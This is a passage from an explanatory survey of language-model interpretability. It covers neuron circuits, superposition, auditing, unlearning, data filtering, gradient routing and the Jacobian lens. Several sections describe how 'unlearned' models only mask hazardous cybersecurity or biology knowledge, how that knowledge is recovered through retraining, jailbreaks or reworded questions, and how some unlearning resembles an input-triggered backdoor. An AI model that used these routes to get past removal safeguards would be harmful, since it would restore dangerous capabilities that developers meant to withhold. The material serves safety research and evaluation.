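| w_gate · x | w_in · x | Activation | What the neuron adds |
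|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | a large multiple of w_out |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | a large multiple of −w_out |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | almost nothing |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | almost nothing |

The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs push the stream in opposite directions. Cammarata calls these signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately, since each may have its own function.

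All three vectors are weights, so they stay the same for every text. Very different texts can open the gate, but the neuron can only add a multiple of w_out. Much of the earlier work described neurons by the texts that activate them, and so left out their output, which is simpler.

### Circuits made of neurons

If a model's concepts didn't line up with its neurons, explaining a behaviour should take many more neurons than dictionary features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. The model had to continue phrases such as "The parents" with a verb in the right form, "are" and not "is". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the gap between the scores of the two verbs, kept the neurons that contributed most, and set all the others to their average activation.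 They then calculated

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with nothing) / (gap in the full model − gap with nothing)

Suppose the gap is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron at its average and 4.6 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. A second test ablates only the circuit, which should remove nearly the whole effect if the circuit contains everything important.

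About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests, roughly the same as the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. Circuits built from those coordinates had to be about 100 times larger. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution eliminated the remaining difference.

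Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment in the chat version of the same model. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Rescaling just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of a set of 50 such questions.

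The groups' names describe them imperfectly. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, one "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'", and changing the "state" group did not change the model's top answer. The 23 neurons are also under a tenth of those the method selected, and Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

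### How many jobs a neuron has

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He attributes the improvement since 2023 to better tools and newer models.

He also warns against taking the number too seriously, because it depends on how many weak activations one counts. When one neuron fires strongly, the text is about the *Titanic*, but when it fires weakly, the text may be about sea voyages in general or steam engines. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a stricter standard. Under it, a neuron stands for "blue" if it is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model towards or away from blue things when someone changes it. The *Titanic* neuron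 would fail this standard because it does not stay near zero on other subjects.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call these uses unrelated. The example is convincing, but the idea also makes it easier to say that a neuron has "one job", since a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two uses.

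His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) ran more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero for every token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

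To count a neuron's functions, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones respond to its output, then grouped the cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare tornado mode. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, a model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from a random passage with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a random passage is seldom related to Colorado and so is easier to rule out than a passage about Utah would be.

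In the more demanding simulation test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers substituted these predictions for the real values. The substitution reversed 73 per cent of the damage from ablation that a perfect replacement could reverse. For example, if ablating the neuron raised the error by 0.10 and a perfect replacement could recover 0.08 of that, the predictions would recover about 0.058. The descriptions therefore capture much of what a neuron does when it fires strongly. They were less precise for weaker activations, on which the model also depends less.

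Avrahamy and colleagues still regard most neurons as mixtures. Their method splits a neuron's weight vector into "channels", each of which favours a small set of words. Removing one channel can switch off one use of the neuron while leaving the others intact. Descriptions that combined a neuron's channels won two to three times as many direct comparisons as descriptions based on other methods. But the number of channels doesn't show how many uses a neuron has, because it partly depends on the researchers' choice to run 50 rounds of the search on every vector.

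### The neuron that adds "John"

Shone and Dunlap examine what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They read its output vector with the J-lens, a linear map used to list the words an activation makes the model more likely to say. Their main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is active when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or asks about the author of the fourth Gospel.

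The gated formula shows what happens in each case. This neuron's gate opens only when its other factor, w_in · x, is negative. With invented numbers, the calculation might run as follows:

- Password cracker: the gate gives 2 and w_in · x is −1.5, so the activation is −3 and the neuron adds 3 × (−w_out).
- Gospel author: the gate gives 1 and w_in · x is −2, so the activation is −2 and the neuron adds 2 × (−w_out).

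The vector −w_out raises the probability of "John", so the neuron does the same thing in both cases, only more strongly in the first. Someone who read only the two prompts, one about hacking and the other about the Bible, would conclude that the neuron mixes unrelated concepts. An automated description of when the neuron fires, written by the kind of method that much of the earlier work used, doesn't mention "John".

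A neuron could still mix unrelated concepts in its output. For example, if its output vector raised both "John" and words about bicycles, the neuron would push the model towards bicycles whenever it promoted the name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that added one concept when its activation was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative would not count as a mixture, because it would never add both at once.

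The count also depends on treating "John" as one concept. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of mixed neurons had not checked whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word. It also cites work showing that a model's activations group by word before they group by meaning. The John neuron fits this pattern. It has one job if neurons are classified by the word they favour, but the evangelist and the password cracker have little in common except the name. A list of words may also describe some other neurons poorly, such as one that helps track open brackets.

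Shone and Dunlap tested whether layers share a common way of representing things by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so someone looking for neurons that add "John" can use the same query in most of them instead of translating it for each one.

### Facts spread over readable neurons

The John neuron can't contain the fact that John wrote the fourth Gospel, because it adds the same vector for the password cracker John the Ripper. The match between the neuron's input vectors and the residual stream links the Gospel to the name. That match depends on what earlier layers have written to the stream, so a fact of this kind needs several parts of the network.

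Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and the model can recall the fact by several paths. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

This fits the evidence from Hochman, Elhelo and their colleagues that a model can recall one fact in several ways. The new result is that many of the neurons involved have recognisable meanings. It doesn't contradict Nanda and colleagues' athlete study, because labelling the neurons in a calculation is easier than explaining how it works.

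Neurons are also less readable than the table of capitals, where a single row states the whole fact. Neurons for "Gospel", "author" and "John" suggest that John wrote the Gospel, but the same three would also be relevant to the claim that someone else wrote it. To tell these claims apart, a researcher has to work out how the neurons affect one another and test the result on the model. Someone who already knows the fact can recognise its parts more easily than someone who doesn't could reconstruct the fact from those parts.

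### From describing neurons to explaining a network

Good descriptions of single neurons don't explain the network if each prediction depends on too many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need. For each token, it kept the most active neurons and set the others to zero, allowing the prediction error to rise by the same 2.9 per cent as in Goodfire's test.

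| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold. If 1 per cent of the contributions in the largest Gemma model mixed two unrelated concepts, each token would involve nearly 3,000 mixed contributions.

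These numbers are far above the 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits, mainly because the tasks differ. Those circuits only had to preserve the choice between two forms of a verb. The other neurons kept their average values, which can still carry information the test sentences share. inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and required good predictions of whatever token came next. A small circuit can explain one choice in a model that needs hundreds of thousands of neurons to process a token of ordinary text.

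inneratom-ai also rechecked Goodfire's sparsity figure. Goodfire had left one expert, which processes every token, out of its count. With that expert included, the original rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. Ranking all of them together brings the number needed down to 12 per cent, so the model is still sparse, though less so than the first figure suggests.

The choice of texts is another source of doubt. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire's two publications, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory of a network should predict what the network does in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters asks which texts the results came from and proposes tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Both requests are reasonable because safety researchers care most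 about unexpected behaviour, and a description that works on ordinary web text may fail to capture it.

The choice of test texts can determine what a neuron seems to represent, even for an ordinary concept. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) uses the example of the for loop, a programming instruction that repeats a step. If every test text that contains the word "for" also contains a loop, a neuron that detects the word will look like one that detects loops. The test also needs texts in which "for" has its everyday meaning.

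### Do readable neurons refute superposition?

Besides defending neurons, Cammarata argues in the essay that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. One famous example came from the image model InceptionV1. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found that a car detector in the model fed into neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car in a combination of unrelated neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

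He also improved the model's architecture and retrained it at the same size on the same data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons had not caused the original's neurons to mix unrelated concepts. When he trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, and did not combine unrelated ones.

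A neuron that responds to several features is not conclusive evidence of superposition. The AI Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways such neurons can arise. The simplest is a rotation. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent two features along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained model comes from a shortage of space and how much from other causes, such as rotation or noise in training.

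Conversely, clean neurons don't rule out superposition in the residual stream. The 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B share a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another. Unless the neurons write only about 4,000 different things between them, some of their output vectors must overlap. Even if the John neuron adds a vector that means only "John", a later neuron that detects "John" will also respond slightly to anything else that lies partly in that direction.

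Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, likewise expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a model that is close to full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. She argues that the stream has a greater need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would create so much interference that correcting it would probably not be worthwhile. She also cites a decomposition of MLP weights with fewer active components than neurons.

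So far, the 2026 studies seem to weaken the case for superposition among strongly active MLP neurons, where it had been the standard explanation for why the neurons looked mixed. They don't refute superposition in general, since *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that it occurs in toy networks, and it is also likely in the residual stream of a language model.

### What an auditor can do with distributed facts

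An auditor can use readable neurons without understanding the whole network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

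Researchers can also use neurons to compare two versions of a model. Shone and Dunlap matched each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original and used the differences to look for behaviours that the finetuning had planted. The comparison is simple because both models have the same neurons, whereas two sparse autoencoders can learn different dictionaries even for the same model.

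Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model can name the password cracker John the Ripper. She can search for neurons that fire on password cracking and neurons that promote the word "John", switch them off, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, she has found part of what produces the answer. To change the answer reliably, she would probably have to alter many neurons, and reversing one that promotes "John" would also affect what the model writes about the Gospel of John.

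If her search finds nothing, she can't conclude that the model lacks the fact. A search for "John" in the automated descriptions would have missed neuron 2760. The model might also recall the name through weakly active neurons or attention layers. The same problem arises when developers try to remove dangerous knowledge. Most of the removal methods Shone and Dunlap tested appear to have hidden the knowledge without erasing it.

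## Checking that knowledge is gone from models trained to forget

Whether a fact is absent from a model is the hardest of the five questions to answer. An auditor can prove that a fact is present by finding it once, but a failed search shows only that the methods tried didn't find it. Nobody has a query that checks a whole network the way a database query checks every row.

The problem matters most in unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Developers who use it on hazardous material have to show that the material is gone. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites two cases in which a search would have misled developers. Probes failed to read hazardous information from models treated with RMU, an unlearning method, but people could still extract it with jailbreaks. And a model trained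 to forget the world of Harry Potter revealed information about it when researchers changed the format of their questions, much as edited models can return to an old answer.

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a second world where the year was 1949 and everything else was the same, and suppose developers train a model there and then make it forget the year. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody can tell from the final weights which world a model comes from:

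I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the right answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning process. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If both years are equally likely at the start, weights that determine the answer carry 1 bit about it, and weights that leave both years equally likely carry 0. A table meets this standard once someone deletes the row, because the remaining table is the same whichever year the row contained. Training a second model for every fact would take far too much compute, so researchers need indirect tests for networks.

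### What unlearning methods optimise

The simplest methods run ordinary training in reverse. Gradient difference, one of the methods that Deeb and Roger tested, minimises

L = −L(forget) + α × L(retain)

L(forget) is the model's prediction error on the texts it should forget, and L(retain) is its error on other texts. The minus sign rewards bad predictions on the first group, and α sets how much the second group counts. Suppose the model gives "1948" a probability of 0.8, an error of −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. If training lowers the probability to 0.01, the error rises to about 4.6, which counts as successful forgetting. But these numbers depend only on the model's output, so a model that no longer stores the year anywhere can get the same score as one that retrieves the year and suppresses it in the last layers.

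Other methods train the model on wrong answers or teach it to say that it doesn't know. RMU disturbs the activations in some layers when a text concerns the forbidden topic and preserves them on other texts. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, also covers methods that filter the model's input, reasoning or activations as it runs. These leave the weights unchanged, so they can't have removed anything from them. *K-Bench* points out that the methods that do change the weights rely on the assumption that answers to a set of test questions are enough to show what knowledge remains.

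Tests for hazardous knowledge often use WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that MATS, an AI safety research programme, describes as a proxy for such knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Guessing among four options gives an average score of 25 per cent, so a score near 25 may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge but no longer picks the right letter. A score far below 25 would be evidence that the model still has the knowledge, because it would have to recognise the right answers to avoid them so reliably.

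Scores can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology part of WMDP.

Newer work confirms that a good result can depend on how the questions are asked. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which models passed standard tests of forgetting but did worse when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 per cent of tests.

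### Retraining on some facts and testing others

One way to look for hidden knowledge is to retrain a model on the material it was trained to forget and measure how quickly its scores recover. A quick recovery could mean that the model still had the knowledge or that the retraining taught it again. These are hard to tell apart because nobody knows how long a model without the knowledge should take to learn it.

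Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by never retraining a model on the facts they tested. They divided a set of unrelated facts into groups, made the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four groups and tested it on a fifth. Suppose a model has unlearned the years of the first Moon landing and of the World Health Organization's founding. Retraining it on the year of the landing doesn't teach it the year of the founding. If it now answers "1948", that year must have been in the weights throughout, and the retraining only undid whatever kept the model from giving it.

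They mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events, questions from school and university subjects, and WMDP questions with the overlaps taken out. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. The result is a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

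Because both models get the same retraining, the ratio corrects for benefits unrelated to hidden facts, such as practice with the format. When unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent, the recovery rate with every method was at least 88 per cent for knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. With RMU, accuracy on the forgotten years remained high after retraining even when the researchers made unlearning strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25 per cent.

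The recovery rate of 88 per cent slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 80 per cent, a model with no knowledge left would still score 25 per cent by guessing, a recovery rate of 31 per cent. A recovery rate of 88 per cent would then mean a score of about 70 per cent, which is 83 per cent of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge would remain.

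Deeb and Roger ran a control with invented people and random birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of these birthdays and retrained it on four groups of them. It scored at most 31.2 per cent on the fifth group, which supports the design because it shows that retraining taught the model almost nothing about the birthdays it was tested on.

The test results can also favour unlearning. When the researchers taught a model the birthdays by finetuning and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35 per cent. Facts from finetuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so studies that teach a model new facts and then delete them probably overstate how well unlearning works.

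As a further check, the researchers built a model in which they knew the facts were only hidden. They let the first half of the layers learn the birthdays, then allowed unlearning to change only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 per cent, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82 per cent. Retraining raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83 per cent, so the test detected the hidden facts.

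A low recovery rate would not prove that the knowledge is gone. If a model still stored each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest. The method also needs facts that give no clues about one another, which rules out skills such as programming. These results are from 2024, so they don't show how well later unlearning methods work.

### Right answers behind a low score

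Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity material. They checked whether the facts remained and compared each model's neurons with those of the original to see how unlearning had lowered its test score. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on their study, gives the main figures. The test had 1,987 multiple-choice questions. The researchers scored it first by the letter the model chose, and then without letters, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer.

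A harmless question with invented numbers shows how the two can disagree. Asked when the World Health Organization was founded, an unlearned model might give these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1946 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| B: 1947 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| C: 1948 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| D: 1949 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The model outputs A, so the usual test counts the fact as forgotten. But among the four years, the model assigns 1948 three times the probability of the next most likely, even though it would rarely generate 1948 in its own text.

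Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25 per cent when judged by the answer letter they chose. When the test compared the text of the answers instead, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning, 新智元 reports. The other nine may have lost the knowledge, or this test may also fail to detect it.

A right answer may rank first just because it sounds more plausible than the wrong ones. Testing a model that never learned the material can show how much plausibility affects the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues trained such models for biology, and the models scored no better than chance in a similar comparison of answer texts. Plausibility alone was not enough to pick out the right answers there, though cybersecurity questions may differ.

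Examining the neurons suggested two broad kinds of masking. In some models, cybersecurity text triggers a disruption of the internal computation. Shone and Dunlap liken this to a backdoor, a trained behaviour that only certain inputs set off. According to 新智元, the models that looked most successful on the usual test belong to this group. In other models, including those trained by gradient ascent (training that only raises the error on the forbidden texts), the right answer seems to emerge partway through the layers before being suppressed near the end. Their training required only bad predictions, which this suppression can produce. When the researchers intervened in some of the models, suppressed answers ranked first again, which is stronger evidence of masking than the text scores alone.

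Masking may be enough in some cases, for example when a company keeps its model's weights private and can also check the inputs and outputs. Once the weights are public, anyone can change them, so masking is much less safe. Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not always require removal, but argue that resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and easy to overestimate.

### Leaving the material out of the training data

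If developers keep a topic out of the training data, they don't have to find and remove it from the model later. They also have a different kind of evidence that the knowledge is absent, because they know what the model was trained on. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

They filtered the text in two stages. First, a word search looked for terms typical of hazardous biology and let through every document with fewer than two of them, which was about 91 per cent. A small language model trained to recognise the topic then classified the rest. The second stage used 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the main model, and the whole run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. A stricter version skipped the second stage and discarded every document that the word search had flagged,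 which was 8.4 per cent of the main training text.

The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. They tested knowledge of hazardous biology with multiple-choice questions, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored lower than an unfiltered one, but filtering was slightly less effective than circuit breaking, a method applied after training that redirects a model's activations on harmful text. Filtering was slightly more effective than circuit breaking in the test that compared answer texts.

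The difference was larger when the researchers tried to undo the protection. Finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon made circuit breaking ineffective but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The filtered models also substantially resisted as many as 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden topic. The researchers report that safeguards added after training had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps. Unlike in Deeb and Roger's test, the retraining text could itself teach the topic, so a rise in scores would not have shown that the models had hidden knowledge. But the lack of a quick rise is good evidence that they had little to recover.

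These models were small, and the researchers stopped training them once the models scored 50 per cent on the public biology questions, so there was less knowledge to keep out than there would be in a leading model. A filter can miss documents, and harmless ones such as chemistry textbooks may contain facts with dangerous uses. Because filtering comes before training, a developer who later wants to exclude another topic has to train the model again.

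Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination they tested withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply the text. The researchers also suggest that a company that doesn't release its weights could benefit by keeping sensitive knowledge in a database and connecting it to a filtered model only for trusted users.

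The researchers also tried training the models on false biology, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. This did not substantially suppress the knowledge, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models attend more to biological concepts and helped them guess.

### Confining a topic to chosen weights

Filtering removes useful knowledge about a topic along with the dangerous knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to let the model learn the topic instead, while controlling where in the network it does so. In ordinary training, each text produces a gradient, which determines how much every weight should change. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this gradient by a mask, usually made of ones and zeros, that depends on the text.

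Suppose a network has four weights and its developers reserve the last two for virology. Training on a virology text would normally change the weights by (0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4). A mask of (0, 0, 1, 1) limits the changes to (0, 0, 0.2, 0.4). If the developers later set the last two weights to zero, they delete everything the network learned from texts labelled as virology. In real networks, the masks usually act on the outputs of whole layers, where they stop the training signal from travelling further back.

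Researchers at Anthropic have developed the idea further. In December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, they confined dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's parameters so that developers could remove it after training. Restoring the removed abilities took seven times as much retraining as after conventional unlearning. A July 2026 study put knowledge with both good and harmful uses into separate modules that developers can switch on or off, so one model could serve users with and without permission to access that knowledge.

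Anthropic has not tested GRAM, its method for this kind of access control, on models as large as the leading ones, and has not used it in any Claude model. The evaluations measured how well the models predict text on a topic and did not test whether they can carry out real tasks.

Labels are a weak point for these methods, as for filtering. If a document about viruses has no label, its gradient can change any weight, and some knowledge of virology may end up outside the weights reserved for it. Switching off a module removes only what that module contains, so developers still have to test whether the rest of the network knows the topic. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

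## Reading what a model is holding in mind with the Jacobian lens

Unlearning and filtering control what a model knows. An auditor may also want to read what the model is working with at a given moment, such as a step towards an answer that it never writes out. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, for this purpose in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They applied it to the residual stream, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas Shone and Dunlap used it to list the words that single neurons promote.

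### From an activation to a list of words

A simpler tool, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last one. It applies the model's final normalisation and then the unembedding matrix W_U, which turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers may represent the same word along a different direction, in which case the scores mean little.

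The J-lens first translates the activation into the directions that the end of the network uses. The translation comes from a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each coordinate of one vector changes when each coordinate of another changes slightly. For every layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h(final, t′) is the stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. (For Sonnet 4.5 they stopped one layer short of the end, because the last layer sometimes added noise.) The readout for an activation h is

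lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the final normalisation and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the logit lens.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the last layer represents "spider" along (1, 0) and "web" along (0, 1), while an earlier layer has them the other way round. The earlier layer's activation (0, 2) then stands for "spider". Without normalisation, the logit lens wrongly scores "spider" at 0 and "web" at 2. The later layers swap the two coordinates, so the Jacobian does too, turning (0, 2) into (2, 0). The J-lens therefore scores "spider" at 2 and "web" at 0.

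Averaging over many texts separates a concept's general effect on what the model says from its effects in particular contexts. A "spider" direction might raise the score of "eight" in a question about legs and the score of "silk" in an article about fabrics. Over a thousand unrelated texts, these specific effects should largely average out, leaving the words that the activation generally disposes the model to say. Because the average includes later positions, these can be words the model would say only several tokens later.

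Researchers had already tried to correct the logit lens by training a tuned lens, which learns a translation for each layer that best predicts the model's final output. The drawback is that it can show the answer in place of the intermediate steps. On a question that leads through Mars to the answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from early on, while the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken intermediate step. The J-lens found that step most reliably on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two.

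### Replacing "spider" with "ant"

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant" inside the activations. Each word in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, the direction along which the lens reads that word. With the vectors for "spider" and "ant" as the columns of a matrix V, the swap is

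c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each vector in the activation, and σ swaps the two amounts. If the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the activation is (3, 0.5, 2), then the amounts are c = (3, 0.5). Swapping them gives (0.5, 3), so the new activation is (0.5, 3, 2). The third coordinate, which stands for everything else in the activation, doesn't change.

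After the swap, the model's top answer was "6". Swaps could also change the model's plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the J-lens showed "fight" before the model had begun the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

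The swaps resemble the exchange of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they don't need a trained dictionary. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping in a random replacement from the same category produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" vector could contain a little of "8", and the "ant" vector a little of "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each change took effect. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

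Arithmetic gives similar evidence. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. The researchers then changed each value without using the J-lens, by adding the difference between the average activations for two numbers. Each change altered the answer only when made around the layers where the J-lens had shown that value.

### One swap for several questions

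Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a model uses a single representation of France to answer many questions, as a database uses a single row. They replaced that representation with the one for China on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the same swap made the model give China's answer to all three.

The researchers repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category and 12 swaps per question. The answer matching the swap came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, swaps of countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and swaps of number words in none, which leaves 34 successes in 96 trials for months and animals combined.

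Failures were most common when the original word was only weakly present in the activations. The model may compute with small numbers in a way the J-lens can't detect, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for the words. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. For countries, at least, one change affects several uses of a concept at once, which weight-editing methods often fail to do, but the change lasts only while the model processes that prompt.

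### A small part of the activation

The vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, usually up to 25, and only with positive weights. The J-space is the set of all such sums. An activation's J-space part is the nearest point in this set, and subtracting it from the activation leaves the remainder.

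The three arrows from the superposition example illustrate the split. If a sum may use only one arrow, the closest match to the activation (2, 1) is twice A, or (2, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). The match accounts for four fifths of the activation's squared length. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part accounted for much less, never explaining more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, warns against interpreting this figure as 10 per cent of the dimensions or of the information.

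The limit of 25 is roughly the median number of J-lens vectors that researchers could add in the middle layers before the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. The model doesn't necessarily hold 25 separate items. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were among the top 25 words of the readout at any one time across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, almost all of them appeared in the readout within the first few items, including animals it had not yet read. Such a readout mostly reflects the category, but a reader could mistake it for a record of the list.

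Two experiments tested how much the J-space part matters. In the first, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model said it, and swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" changed the answer. The researchers then built a vector for each concept without the J-lens, using the model's activations after requests to talk about that concept. On average, only 6 to 7 per cent of each vector's variance lay in the J-space. They scaled the J-space parts and the remainders to the same size and swapped each separately.

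The second experiment did the same for the unspoken step in 90 two-step questions. Here the J-space part typically made up 10 to 15 per cent of the concept's vector.

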